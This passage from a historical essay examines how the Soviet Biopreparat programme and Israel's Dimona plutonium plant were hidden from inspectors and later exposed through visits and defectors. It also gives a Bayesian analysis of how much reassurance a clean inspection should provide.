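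Stepnogorsk is the best documented of them, largely because the government of newly independent Kazakhstan let outsiders in. Construction began in 1982 behind Progress, a civilian biotechnology plant that supplied the secret site with electricity, heat and trained staff. Anyone trying to judge the secret plant by its energy use would have had to separate its share from Progress's. The secret plant employed 350 people in 1984 and about 800 by 1991. Some of them developed vaccines, medicines and herbicides, and Progress adopted their improved process for making ethanol. Bozheyeva and colleagues describe the plant as one of six that Biopreparat kept mothballed for "special time", the Soviet term for mobilisation for total war.

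Whether a reserve plant breaks the treaty is much harder to judge than whether a stockpile does. The convention bans agents that have no peaceful justification, along with weapons and equipment designed to use them, but it doesn't limit fermentation capacity. In peacetime a reserve plant may contain no forbidden agent, and it looks like an ordinary civilian plant. It is part of a weapons programme because of a mobilisation order in a safe, a set of manuals, and some employees who know what their wartime jobs would be.

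Spare capacity also has legitimate uses. Soviet planners kept wartime reserves in many industries, and since the Covid-19 pandemic several governments have paid companies to keep vaccine capacity ready for the next one. If inspectors treated every idle fermenter as a violation, most of their accusations would be false, but ignoring idle fermenters would let a state prepare for production while truthfully denying that it had any weapons. Iraq later exploited this uncertainty by presenting its biological weapons plant at Al Hakam as an animal feed factory.

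The fermentation building at Stepnogorsk could have belonged to a drug company, but the site also had bunkers designed for filling bomblets, which no drug company needs. Filling machines arguably fall under the treaty's ban on equipment. The Soviet Union removed its filling machines and destroyed its stockpiles between 1989 and 1991, so much of the clearest physical evidence was gone by the time foreign visitors began to arrive in 1991.

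Nobody knows how well the reserve plants would have worked. Stepnogorsk never ran at full capacity, and the large output figures Western experts have published are estimates of what it could have made once mobilised. Estimates for an untried plant deserve some caution, since Iraq's separators at Tarmiya fell far short of their design. But fermentation was a mature industry in the Soviet Union, whereas enriching uranium with magnets was new to Iraq.

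### What did not fit the civilian story

In hindsight, these sites clearly had features that a drug maker would not have needed, but few of those features were both visible from outside and hard to explain away.

| Feature | Could outsiders see it? | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Earth-covered bunkers with a railway spur | Yes, from satellites, though not what was inside | Shelters or emergency stores |
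| Remote site, fences and checkpoints | Yes | Common in Soviet industry; sensible around dangerous microbes |
| A post-box number for an address, and few scientific papers | Yes, for anyone who compared journals and directories | Censorship of much ordinary research |
| Filtered air, sealed doors and rooms kept at low pressure | Hardly, without going inside | Normal in laboratories that study dangerous diseases |
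| Capacity far above actual output | Only roughly, from the size of the buildings | Bad planning, or a reserve for epidemics |
| Military funding and officers in charge | No, only through documents or staff | Research on defence |

Satellite images could show the bunkers at Stepnogorsk, which looked like small grassy hills, but not their two-metre concrete walls or the refrigerated rooms inside some of them. Visible security was even less informative. Visitors to an agricultural institute at Gvardeyskiy, also in Kazakhstan, had to pass three security posts. The institute belonged to the Agriculture Ministry, but its director held military rank. Although it worked on weapons against crops and livestock, a laboratory that handles infectious animal diseases should have some security anyway.

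The strongest sign of Biopreparat's military purpose was probably its source of funding, which was also the hardest to discover. A vaccine company may have sealed rooms and more fermenters than it needs, but its budget does not normally come from the defence ministry under a general's supervision. Missing publications were easier to spot, because an institute with thousands of scientists would usually publish steadily, and anyone with access to a good library could notice a gap. But Soviet censorship was so broad that a gap was weak evidence of a weapons programme.

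The plant's economics were another clue, but one that emerged only after the Soviet Union collapsed. When Kazakhstan tried to turn Stepnogorsk into a civilian business in the 1990s, power and upkeep made its products too expensive to sell. American specialists who visited in 1997 found that the buildings did not meet international standards for making pharmaceuticals, though they thought the site could still produce ethanol or insecticides. Many genuine Soviet factories also failed in those years, so these problems alone would not have exposed the plant. But an inspector with access to its accounts could reasonably have asked who was buying its products.

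### What Western governments believed before 1989

Western governments suspected Soviet violations of the convention well before they knew about Biopreparat, and the Sverdlovsk accident strengthened their suspicions. In January 1984 the U.S. government formally reported Soviet non-compliance to Congress, according to the U.S. State Department (2025). The accusation was correct, but the first substantial information about the size and organisation of the civilian side came only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran the Leningrad institute, defected to Britain.

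| | Before October 1989 | Learned later |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a programme? | Strongly suspected | Yes, and Russia's president admitted it in 1992 |
| Who carried it out? | Little known beyond the military side | Military institutes together with a civilian organisation of about 40 sites |
| How would it supply a war? | Little known | Some stockpiles, plus reserve plants meant to switch over |

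American officials made the opposite mistake about chemical weapons, which worried them more than biological weapons but had a smaller role in Soviet plans. Harold Brown and Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's defence secretary and national security adviser, both thought the Soviet Union was likely to use chemical weapons in a major war. Zilinskas blames this partly on Soviet deception about their strength, and quotes a Soviet general who called them a secondary weapon. Meanwhile, the very large Soviet biological programme went mostly unseen.

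Moscow misjudged Washington as well. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and in August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured a former weapons site that was becoming a cancer laboratory, but complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet officials believed the Americans had merely moved the work into universities and private companies, much as the Soviet Union was about to move its own into civilian industry.

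### How good the evidence is

Most of what historians know about Biopreparat comes from people who worked there. Zilinskas and Leitenberg based their 2012 history on interviews with former staff, scientists' autobiographies and Russian journalism. These witnesses knew their own laboratories well, but they learned about military plans mainly from army colleagues, sometimes in casual conversation. Zilinskas acknowledges that none of the people interviewed had the clearance to know how the Soviet Union would have used the weapons, so their accounts of possible targets are informed guesses.

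Alibek's memoir needs more care. He ran Stepnogorsk before becoming Biopreparat's deputy director, and he defected in 1992. But the book's subtitle overstates his position by calling him the man who ran the programme. His best-known claim, that the Soviet Union had prepared long-range missiles to carry biological weapons, has not held up. He did not mention it when American officials first questioned him, and US intelligence does not believe such a weapon existed. He is more convincing on the factories he managed, where other people could check what he said.

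Some papers of Vitaly Kataev, a Central Committee official who dealt with the defence industry, have reached researchers, so Zilinskas goes slightly too far in writing that all Soviet documents on the programme remain classified. The papers show that the Politburo discussed in 1986 how to get rid of stockpiles before inspectors might arrive under a future chemical weapons treaty. One of these papers, a May 1990 memorandum to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, described the programme but also contained false information, including a claim that the Americans had one too.

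Anthony Rimmington, a British specialist on Soviet biotechnology, has studied the programme through the civilian industry that hid it. His work is a useful check on memoirs, because a factory's products and changes of ownership leave records that do not depend on a defector's memory. The buildings at Stepnogorsk are stronger evidence still, because the American and Kazakh officials who agreed in 1996 to dismantle the plant's military equipment could see it directly.

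The secrecy has misled researchers before. Between 1990 and 1993, an American team interviewed former Soviet military planners for a two-volume study of strategy. According to Zilinskas, the words "biology" and "biological" appear nowhere in the study. The planners either did not know about the programme or chose not to mention it.

### What is still closed

President Boris Yeltsin admitted the Soviet violation in 1992 and ordered the programme closed. That September, Russia promised the United States and Britain access to its biological facilities. American and British teams visited several Biopreparat sites between 1991 and 1994, but never the Defence Ministry's three institutes. After Vladimir Putin came to power at the end of 1999, Russia went back to saying that the Soviet work had been purely defensive.

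The three institutes now belong to one organisation, the 48th Central Scientific Research Institute. In an interview with the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, republished by The Geopost, former Pentagon official Andrew Weber said that the institutes "remained black boxes to the outside world". He also said that American intelligence watches them closely, but that defensive work is hard to tell from illegal offensive work.

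In its April 2025 report on arms control compliance, the State Department concluded that Russia still has an offensive biological weapons programme and had "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet one. The department cited costly renovation at Sergiyev Posad, which continued in 2024. It also noted that Russia has never listed its military sites in the annual declarations that the convention's members have promised to exchange, and that the two governments did not discuss the matter that year.

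The declarations are stronger evidence than the renovation, because other governments receive them and can check what is missing. The renovation shows that Russia is spending money, but a modern defensive laboratory would need much the same building. *Horrors of Our Little Town*, a Russian investigation by the Dossier Center, traces the building work at the 48th Institute and its chemical counterparts to a strategy for defence against biological and chemical weapons that Putin signed in 2016. The finding that the programme is offensive must therefore rest largely on intelligence that Washington has not published. The accusation is serious, and Washington's record on such accusations is mixed, since it was right about the Soviet Union in 1984 but wrong about Iraq in 2003.

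A newer site resembles the old pattern more closely. In August 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence agency released a satellite image of building work on Lisiy Island, north-west of Moscow (published in Mukhina, 2026, *Intelligence*). The laboratory there is officially a civilian Center for Experimental Physiology that studies animal diseases. Ukrainian officials allege that it works for Russia's Defence Ministry (The New Voice of Ukraine, *HUR*). They also say that the state security service guards it and that the surrounding waters have been closed since 2023.

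Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in making the charge, but journalists found some support for it a few weeks later. RFE/RL's *A Secluded Russian Island May Hold Bioweapons Secrets* reports that the centre is affiliated with an institute accused of developing biological weapons. Bordovskyi's *Russia Created a Centre for Work with Dangerous Viruses on a Secret Island* (2026) reports that the centre's director, Vladimir Maksimov, came from the 48th Institute and once headed the military's virology centre.

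Biopreparat looked like a civilian laboratory with a military director, so the link to the 48th Institute deserves more attention than the laboratory's location on Lisiy island. The United States, Germany and Denmark have all put animal disease laboratories on islands to stop infections from spreading, though a Ukrainian official called this location unusual even for work on disease. Nothing published so far shows what the scientists on Lisiy are doing.

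Outsiders have trouble getting answers even about Russia's civilian laboratories. In the autumn of 2026 an employee of a plague research institute in Siberia died, and Russian officials gave conflicting accounts, according to the Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia's anti-plague laboratory* (2026). Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026), quoting the Wall Street Journal, reported that Washington told Moscow that withholding the details went against Russia's international health obligations. The anti-plague institutes mainly track and study natural outbreaks, but Zilinskas wrote in 2016 that they were as closed to outsiders as the military institutes.

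## Controlling what visitors see: Dimona and the Soviet laboratories

A cover story is less convincing to foreign experts who get inside a facility, so a government that admits them also has to control what they see, whom they meet and how long they stay. Israel did this at Dimona throughout the 1960s, and Soviet officials tried to do it at four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. The Americans who toured Dimona went home largely reassured, but the British and American experts who visited the institutes came away more suspicious.

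### From textile plant to research reactor

In September 1960 Ogden Reid, the American ambassador to Israel, flew over the Negev desert in a helicopter with Addy Cohen, a senior Israeli treasury official. When somebody on board asked about a large building site, Addy Cohen said it was a textile plant, though he knew it was not. More than fifty years later he told the historians Cohen and Burr (*The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project*, 2015) that he had made up the answer on the spot, thinking of a relative of his wife who had designed a real textile plant at Dimona. In December 1960, however, he had told the Americans "that was our story at the time", which sounds more like an agreed cover story.

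Israelis later told one American official that they were building a large agricultural research station, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Memo Regarding Visit to Suspected Israeli Nuclear Installation* (1960). On 21 December, Ben-Gurion told parliament that it was a 24,000-kilowatt research reactor that would serve agriculture, health and science and train Israelis to build power reactors in the future (JTA's *Ben Gurion Reports on New Atomic Reactor Stresses Peaceful Purposes*). Two days later, JTA's *Construction Work on Israel's New Atomic Reactor is Kept No Secret* (1960) dismissed the charge of deception because anyone could see the site from the road and busloads of workers left Beersheba for it every morning. The site was indeed visible, but Israel was hiding its purpose.

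A small research reactor at Soreq, which the United States supplied and which started up in June 1960, helped conceal Dimona. When the head of Israel's atomic energy commission mentioned plans for an "experimental reactor" to an American diplomat in 1958, US intelligence assumed he meant Soreq.

American analysts doubted from the start that Dimona was for research. *Israeli Reactor Site*, written by the Atomic Energy Commission's intelligence staff on 9 December 1960, pointed to the tight security, the scale of the project and power lines that seemed too large for a research reactor. The staff thought the most likely explanation was a reactor able to make about 30 kg of plutonium a year, nearly four significant quantities.

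The report written a week earlier, which Burr and Cohen published in 2024, had already identified a plutonium separation plant but did not explain how its writers knew. Later estimates assumed that Israel had not yet decided whether to build one. In *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb*, Cohen and Burr (2025) call the disappearance of the finding a mystery, unless only a handful of people ever saw it. Because the finding had disappeared, the scientists who went to Dimona were watching for a future plant when France had already agreed to supply one.

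### The American visits

President Kennedy made good relations with Israel conditional on a visit to Dimona. Israel put him off for weeks, then on 10 April 1961 offered a date in mid-May. American officials called the tour an "inspection" among themselves and a "visit" when they spoke to Israelis.

| Date | Notice | Time at Dimona | Hosts and escorts | Areas seen | Team's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
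| 20 May 1961 | Over five weeks | Part of a six-day trip | Manes Pratt, the director, and senior staff | The unfinished complex, on a planned tour | Peaceful; nothing concealed |
| 26 September 1962 | None to the visitors | 40 minutes | Yuval Ne'eman of Soreq; Dimona's engineers | The reactor and some other buildings | A research reactor |
| January 1964 | About five weeks | 11 hours | Moshe Gilboa, escort officer | "All significant facilities", the team believed | Two to three years from a first device |
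| 30 January 1965 | About eight weeks | 10½ hours | Igal Talmi, a physicist; Gilboa; Pratt | Reactor, laboratories and fuel plants, but not the workshops | No weapons programme likely soon |
| 2 April 1966 | Arranged in advance | 10¾ hours | Amos de-Shalit, a physicist; a defence ministry escort; Joseph Tulipman, the new director | Almost every building, some chosen at random | No evidence of weapons work; deception unlikely |
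| 22 April 1967 | Arranged in advance | Part of a five-day trip | De-Shalit and Tulipman | Reactor, fuel store and laboratories | No sign of weapons work; no separation plant |

In 1962, two American scientists came to check the reactor at Soreq, and Ne'eman took them to see the Dead Sea. On the way back, he said they were passing Dimona and he could arrange a meeting with the director. The director was out, so engineers gave them a quick tour. Cohen and Burr write in *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* that the two Americans were not sure whether they were guests or inspectors. Their hosts invited them to return the next morning, but that would have delayed their journey home by four days.

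CIA officials complained that the 40-minute tour had not met basic intelligence needs, and they noticed that the hosts had explained some of the equipment differently in 1961. The State Department still told other governments that the latest observations "again confirm" Israel's peaceful intentions, in an October 1962 telegram included in the Jewish Virtual Library's *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program*.

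The 1965 team left the most detailed record of how a host can shape a longer visit. Brown, an Atomic Energy Commission official, sent the team's report to Congress (Brown 1965). The three scientists had asked to start on Friday afternoon, but their escort said too many people would still be working there, so they went on Saturday, the Jewish sabbath. When they arrived, a Dimona official had their cameras locked in the boot of the car and handed them a typed schedule. It left out two uranium plants that were wholly or partly shut down, and allowed an hour and a half for lunch.

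The team got both plants added and cut lunch to half an hour. Dimona's scientists had prepared long talks about their research, and the visitors had to cut them short, sometimes rudely, because their hosts did not want them to stay into the evening. When the team asked about Israel's uranium purchases abroad, the Israelis said the question was "outside the scope of this visit".

The 1961, 1966 and 1967 visits to Dimona also fell on Saturdays. In 1965, Israel said the reason was secrecy, since a Friday visit would have meant telling many more people why the Americans were there. That may well have been true, but the Saturday timing also meant that the visitors met very few employees their hosts had not chosen.

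Access was better in 1966. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Preliminary Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1966), the team entered all the buildings it picked at random and got frank answers to every question. Its members were also more careful than they usually get credit for, writing that Israel might have deceived them, that they could not rule out another reactor or chemical plant elsewhere in the country, and that undeclared uranium might have passed through the reactor between visits. In its covering letter, the commission mentioned a "bare possibility" that the reactor had made about 3 kg of plutonium since January 1965. But the team and the commission thought an innocent explanation far more likely.

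The 1967 team had the best reason to look hard. In February, Israeli sources had told the US embassy that Israel had finished, or was about to finish, a separation plant at Dimona and was six to eight weeks from a bomb. The State Department's intelligence office found parts of this plausible and wanted the next team to investigate. The notes to a telegram by Rusk in *Lyndon Johnson Administration* record that the ambassador was more doubtful and thought Dimona was not running "at full blast". No released document shows whether the team had heard the allegations.

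The team asked to wipe surfaces for traces of radioactive material. De-Shalit consulted somebody and refused, saying the original agreement ruled out instruments, photographs and sampling. The visitors had no time to open the containers in the uranium plant, so they took their hosts' word that no more ore concentrate had arrived. They also asked whether the French company Saint-Gobain was designing a separation plant for Israel, and their hosts said no. Their *Preliminary Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1967) stated flatly that Dimona had no such plant, finished or under construction, and within weeks Israel assembled its first nuclear devices.

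### The plant under the ground

Saint-Gobain had supplied the plant. Cohen and Burr (2021), in *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans' Noses*, describe it as a six-storey underground facility finished in about 1965. The official French-Israeli agreement allowed for it only tacitly, and the company dealt with Israel under a separate contract. Cohen and Burr say it is unknown whether the CIA learned of the firm's role before 1986, when the former Dimona technician Mordechai Vanunu described the plant publicly. The question in 1967 shows that someone on the American side had at least thought of Saint-Gobain by then, though the firm was an obvious guess because it had worked on France's own nuclear programme.

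The visitors searched for a separation plant mainly by looking for the facilities it would need. Used reactor fuel is dangerously radioactive, so workers separating plutonium from it have to handle it behind thick walls, test samples in shielded laboratories and store highly radioactive liquid waste. At Dimona the 1966 team found no shielded laboratory. The waste evaporator had only 18 inches of concrete around it, far too little for waste from separating plutonium, and the director said that three buried waste tanks had never held any. These sensible checks would have exposed a plant that shared its services with the rest of the site, but could all miss a plant with its own underground laboratories and waste handling.

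The Israelis also gave the visitors a particular place to look. In 1961 Ben-Gurion told Kennedy that Israel would have a small pilot plant for separating plutonium in three or four years. In 1964 the Israelis said they had postponed the plant indefinitely, and showed the Americans the space set aside for it. In 1966 the team went back to a room that the Israelis had earlier named as a possible location, about 20 feet by 40, and found it full of air filters. The room became part of the evidence that no plant existed. The abandoned plan for a small plant distracted attention from the large one, though nobody has shown that Israel intended this.

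Choosing buildings at random did not help either, because the team could pick only from buildings it knew about. In September 1963, however, Levi Eshkol, who had succeeded Ben-Gurion as prime minister that year, told senior colleagues he was afraid the Americans would find the plant, which was still under construction.

### How strong the evidence of deception is

Historians can now document some of Israel's deceptions very well, but others rest on much thinner evidence.

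| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| An official called the site a textile plant | US embassy records and the official's own account | Firm, although he may have improvised it |
| The research story hid a weapons project | Vanunu, and Francis Perrin, who headed France's atomic energy commission at the time | Firm |
| Israel hid the separation plant from visitors | The same witnesses, Eshkol's remarks in 1963 and the visit reports | Firm |
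| Ne'eman staged the 1962 tour to avoid a formal visit | His own later account, which fits a US memorandum from December 1962 | Strong |
| Staff prepared the site for weeks before each visit | Cohen and Burr's reconstruction | Likely |
| The reactor records were false or incomplete | Low recorded output, compared with later accounts of heavy use | Likely, but an inference |
| Israel exaggerated Dimona's troubles in 1965 | Cohen and Burr's suspicion | Uncertain |
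| Visitors saw a false control room | Anonymous Israeli sources in a 1991 book by the journalist Seymour Hersh | Weak |

According to records the Israelis showed visitors to Dimona in 1966, the reactor had run at 7.8 per cent of its capacity over the previous year, mostly for tests and training. Cohen and Burr write that Israel was removing and reprocessing the fuel every six months, and had begun making plutonium by 1966. These accounts can hardly both be true of the same period unless the visitors saw only part of the record.

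If Israel did falsify the records, it had a motive to make the instruments agree with them, which makes Hersh's story plausible. Nothing in the released visit reports confirms the story, but nothing would if the trick had worked. It remains a claim from unnamed people in a single book, and the visits would have failed even without the trick.

The slowdown in 1965 is harder to judge because much of it was real. Washington had offered to help Israel with a nuclear plant for desalinating seawater. The plant would have used a different type of reactor and left Dimona without its stated purpose. Pratt complained to the visitors about money and talked of closing the reactor. Cohen and Burr accept that the slowdown happened but think it served the cover story. Pratt's complaints could have supported that story even if he was sincerely bitter.

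### Skill or reluctance

According to most accounts, the Americans failed to find the plant because Israel hid it very well and Washington did not push hard enough.

Israeli skill clearly mattered, since Dimona's managers kept to one story for eight years and had real research to back it up. But American officials understood early on that the visits were too weak. According to a June 1963 memorandum reproduced by the Jewish Virtual Library, a reactor of this size would need new fuel about every two years if used for research, but about every six months if used to make weapons plutonium. The American agencies therefore rejected Israel's proposed terms. In July 1963, Kennedy asked Eshkol for visits every six months, with access to all areas, including any separation plant.

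In December 1964 the State Department asked for two full days at Dimona, the operating records and the right to take independent measurements. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020), a copy of a National Security Archive publication, reports that Eshkol refused. He said the Americans must come as "invited guests" and that anything more would infringe Israeli sovereignty, and Washington accepted these terms.

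American leaders wanted inspections partly to reassure President Nasser of Egypt and slow an arms race in the Middle East, so a clean result was useful to them in itself. They also had to consider their other dealings with Israel and with its supporters in the United States. In July 1969 another inspection team complained about the rules and concluded that its own government was "not prepared to support a real 'inspection' effort", according to the National Security Archive's *Americans Visit Dimona*. The visits ended after President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an understanding that September.

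French officials also misled Washington. In November 1960 a member of France's atomic energy commission flatly denied that it was helping Israel build a power reactor. The denial was technically true, but only because Dimona was not a power reactor (National Security Archive, *Dimona Revealed*).

Cohen and Burr call the failure "practically unavoidable", but also think that a tougher administration would have had a real chance of seeing through the deception. The second judgment seems better. A longer tour alone would probably not have revealed an underground plant. Wipe samples and independent measurements might have, and a demand for them would have forced Israel to accept or openly refuse. A refusal after a serious American ultimatum would have been much more revealing than the polite refusals that Washington accepted. Israel was skilled at deceiving the inspectors, but the inspections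 stayed easy to pass because the United States was reluctant to press for stricter ones.

### The Soviet institutes in January 1991

The British and American experts who went to the Soviet Union in January 1991 had an advantage over the Dimona teams because Pasechnik, the 1989 defector, had told their governments what to look for. After London and Washington confronted Moscow in 1990, Soviet leaders agreed to open four Biopreparat institutes, on condition that Soviet experts could visit American sites. The four were Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, Vector in Siberia, and the institutes at Obolensk and Lyubuchany, south of Moscow. All four were research centres, and the list included none of Biopreparat's reserve factories.

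Alibek, then Biopreparat's deputy director, helped run the tour. By his account in *Biohazard*, staff removed or disguised incriminating equipment, disinfected laboratories and rehearsed answers. They also filled the days with speeches, slow bus rides and long meals with plenty of alcohol to leave the visitors less time in the laboratories. British and American participants also remember long delays and unusually clean, quiet laboratories.

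One of the two incidents that most damaged the Soviet account happened at Obolensk, where the visitors came to a heavy steel test chamber whose light did not work. When one of them switched on a torch, his hosts tried to stop him. He saw marks on the metal that looked like damage from small explosions. Scientists would need such explosions to test how a bomb spreads microbes, but not to develop a vaccine. The hosts said the marks were dents workmen had made while fitting the door.

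At Vector, the British microbiologist David Kelly asked a laboratory worker which virus the staff were using, and the worker said smallpox. An international arrangement allowed only two laboratories, in Atlanta and Moscow, to hold that virus, and Vector was not one of them. Senior staff quickly denied what the worker had said.

The participants gave these accounts years later, and details differ, but people from both sides describe the tour in broadly similar terms. The visitors told their governments that the Soviet programme was offensive. Neither incident alone would have proved this, since dents can have other causes and a technician can misspeak. The incidents were persuasive because they were consistent with what Pasechnik had said.

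### Visits in return

Soviet experts toured American sites in December 1991, just before the Soviet Union broke up. They visited Fort Detrick in Maryland, once the centre of the American biological weapons programme, as well as an army test range in Utah, a former weapons plant in Arkansas and a vaccine laboratory in Pennsylvania. Alibek recalls that the group insisted on inspecting a suspicious-looking building that turned out to hold salt for icy roads. He decided that the United States had no biological weapons programme. By his account, military members of the group were determined to report that it had one, and he left Biopreparat soon afterwards.

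In the Trilateral Statement of September 1992, Russia promised much better access than the Dimona teams ever had. Each side could visit non-military biological sites at any time, take samples, interview staff and make recordings, while protecting commercial secrets. Visits to military sites would follow. British and American experts went to several Russian plants in late 1993 and early 1994, including Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk. At Pokrov, which officially made animal vaccines, they found hardened bunkers and far more equipment for growing viruses in eggs than that work seemed to need.

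The return visits caused trouble because Russia was entitled to investigate American sites on the same grounds. Its experts visited Pfizer drug plants, among other places. One plant, in Indiana, stood on a site where the US Army had built a factory for anthrax bombs during the Second World War. Pfizer had since used it to make antibiotics, but Russian officials cited its history and capacity as signs that the United States was keeping weapons plants in reserve. British and American experts had reasoned in much the same way about Berdsk and Omutninsk. They had stronger evidence, including testimony from defectors, but when each side may investigate whatever it finds suspicious, there is no agreed way to decide whose suspicions are reasonable. American drug companies also objected to showing foreign officials their production methods over a dispute that had nothing to do with them.

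The three governments never agreed on rules for military sites. Visits stopped in 1994, and the talks gradually ended over the next few years. Later treaties have tried to protect secrets during inspections through managed access, which lets a host cover sensitive items as long as the inspector can still settle the question of compliance.

### How much a clean visit should reassure

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, can be used to calculate how much suspicion of a site should fall when experts visit and find nothing, as they reported at Dimona. The reduction depends on how often an innocent site would pass the inspection and how often a guilty one would.

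Take an invented case with 200 suspect sites, of which 100 are innocent and 100 guilty. Before any visit, the chance that a given site is guilty is 50 per cent. Suppose that 95 of the innocent sites pass. The other five fail because of something odd but harmless. Suppose also that the guilty sites hide their work well, so that 80 of them pass. In all, 175 sites pass, and 80 of those are guilty:

80 ÷ (95 + 80) = 46 per cent

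The visit has barely reduced the suspicion. Now suppose that a stricter inspection lets only 20 of the guilty sites through:

20 ÷ (95 + 20) = 17 per cent

Visitors could write exactly the same report about a site hiding a weapons programme as about one with nothing to hide. The value of a favourable report therefore depends almost entirely on how hard it was for a site hiding a programme to get one.

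American intelligence analysts seem to have reasoned this way in 1961. The first Dimona team said nothing had been concealed from it, but a national intelligence estimate a few months later still concluded that Israel was at least putting itself in a position to make weapons quickly. Cohen and Burr find that the visit didn't change the analysts' opinion. The analysts' response was reasonable, given how much Israel controlled the tour.

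Repeating a weak inspection adds little if the hosts hide the same plant in the same way every time, because a site that passes once will probably pass again. The Dimona visits were much closer to this than to a series of independent tests. If the visits were independent and a guilty site had an 80 per cent chance of passing each one, seven clean results would lower a 50 per cent suspicion to about 23 per cent.

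Several conditions of access change how often a guilty site passes:

- **Notice.** Israel had between five and eight weeks to prepare for the visits of 1961, 1964 and 1965. The 1962 tour came as a surprise only to the visitors.
- **Timing.** Annual visits to a reactor that can produce a load of weapons plutonium every six months may miss an entire cycle. American officials themselves reportedly called their 1966 findings tentative because one inspection a year could not be conclusive (JTA's *U.S. Experts Find Israel Reactor Is Not Producing Atomic Weapons*).
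- **People.** A junior employee at Vector gave away what the managers had rehearsed how to hide. The Dimona teams came on Saturdays and spoke mostly to people their hosts had selected.
- **Samples and instruments.** A host can coach the staff and rewrite the records, but it is much harder to remove every trace of plutonium from a building.
- **Outside information.** Pasechnik's account made ordinary equipment look significant. Without something similar, the Dimona teams had no reason to doubt the map they were given.

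Stricter inspections also find more harmless oddities, so more innocent sites fail. If only 70 of the 100 innocent sites passed the strict inspection, a clean result would still lower the suspicion to 22 per cent. But 30 of the 110 sites that failed would be innocent, and their governments would have to explain the harmless findings, as the Americans had to explain a large store of salt in 1991.

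## How the secrets came out: defectors, employees and suppliers

The experts who toured the Soviet institutes in January 1991 were checking what Pasechnik had told their governments. Insiders also helped expose the Iraqi and Israeli programmes. Elsewhere the decisive evidence came from equipment suppliers, from exiles, or from spies and inspectors.

A hidden programme usually comes out in stages, which may be years apart. At first, outsiders have suspicions but few details. Later, an intelligence service may learn enough to be sure but keep it secret. Public proof comes when other governments and ordinary people can examine the evidence, or when the state confesses. For the Soviet biological weapons programme, these stages came with the Sverdlovsk accident in 1979, Pasechnik's defection in 1989 and Yeltsin's admission in 1992.

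In the table, "first solid exposure" means the earliest known date when outsiders had detailed evidence of the hidden work, whether or not they published it. Most starting dates are approximate.

| Programme | Start | First solid exposure | Years hidden | Source of the exposure | Public proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel: plutonium plant | By 1963 | 1986 | At least 23 | A former technician with photographs | 1986 |
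| Soviet Union: Biopreparat | 1974 | October 1989 | 15 | An institute director who defected | 1992 |
| Iraq: electromagnetic enrichment | About 1981 | Mid-1991 | About 10 | A defector, then inspectors | 1991 |
| Iran: centrifuge enrichment | 1985 | August 2002 | 17 | An exiled opposition group | 2003 |
| North Korea: undeclared plutonium | About 1989 | 1992 | About 3 | Inspectors' samples | 1993 |
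| North Korea: uranium enrichment | Late 1990s | 2002 | About 5 | Intelligence on its purchases | 2010 |
| Libya: centrifuge enrichment | 1995 | About 2000 | About 5 | Spies inside its supply network | December 2003 |
| Syria: reactor | About 2001 | Early 2007 | About 6 | Photographs obtained by Israeli intelligence | 2008 |

Some of these entries are debatable. Libya decided to revive its programme in 1995, but its secret nuclear work began in the early 1980s. The Iranian exiles who named the enrichment site at Natanz never fully explained how they knew about it, and American intelligence may have known first. Analysts argued for years over the 2002 evidence on North Korea, until its government showed visiting American scientists a hall full of centrifuges.

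### Vladimir Pasechnik

In 1974 the Soviet Defence Ministry offered Pasechnik his own laboratory in Leningrad, with an unlimited budget and 400 of the best scientists he could recruit. He later said he learned its real purpose only once it was running, according to his obituary (Wright 2001, *Vladimir Pasechnik*). His institute developed equipment and production methods for the rest of Biopreparat, so he knew a good deal about the other sites' work. In October 1989 he travelled to France on a trip that Alibek had approved, and defected to Britain.

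Christopher Davis, a British defence intelligence officer, helped to debrief Pasechnik. In PBS Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis*, he says that British analysts firmly believed in a large Soviet programme by the mid-to-late 1980s, though academics were dismissive of the idea. The analysts had "quite a lot of the bones" but little detail about weapons. Davis was most struck to read, in the first report on Pasechnik, that part of the programme was strategic, meaning that its weapons were for use against an enemy's homeland and could decide a war.

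Alibek and his colleagues took comfort in knowing that Pasechnik had never worked on weapons production and could pass on little more than hearsay about it.

The British were cautious about Pasechnik at first because hardly anyone in the West had heard of him. They questioned him for months, brought in specialists from other fields and shared the results with the Americans. David Kelly, the microbiologist who later asked about smallpox at Vector, describes the checking in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). The two governments also used other intelligence, including satellite images, to judge Pasechnik's credibility. They then chose the four institutes for the 1991 visits because he knew them well. At the Leningrad institute he had directed, the hosts said that test chambers were for farming projects and that special milling machines ground salt. The visitors could compare these answers with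 what Pasechnik had told them.

David Kelly concludes that the visits confirmed Pasechnik's account of the sites they covered and gave the visitors confidence in what he had said about other sites. That confidence was reasonable, but it was an extrapolation, because nobody had checked his account of any site he knew only at second hand.

The defection took effect slowly and mostly in secret. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) includes Soviet papers with notes of a joint British and American protest on 14 May 1990. Alibek dates the protest to late 1989 and Davis to April 1990, which shows that honest witnesses can misremember dates. In August 1990 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons.

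Alibek writes that London and Washington agreed to keep the affair quiet in return for a full Soviet answer, which they never got. The two governments did not want to weaken Gorbachev or endanger other arms control talks. Biopreparat's managers, who knew at once that Pasechnik had gone, decided to destroy everything at his institute related to secret work. Weapons research continued elsewhere for two more years. The British press did not name Pasechnik until January 1993, according to The Spectator (1993).

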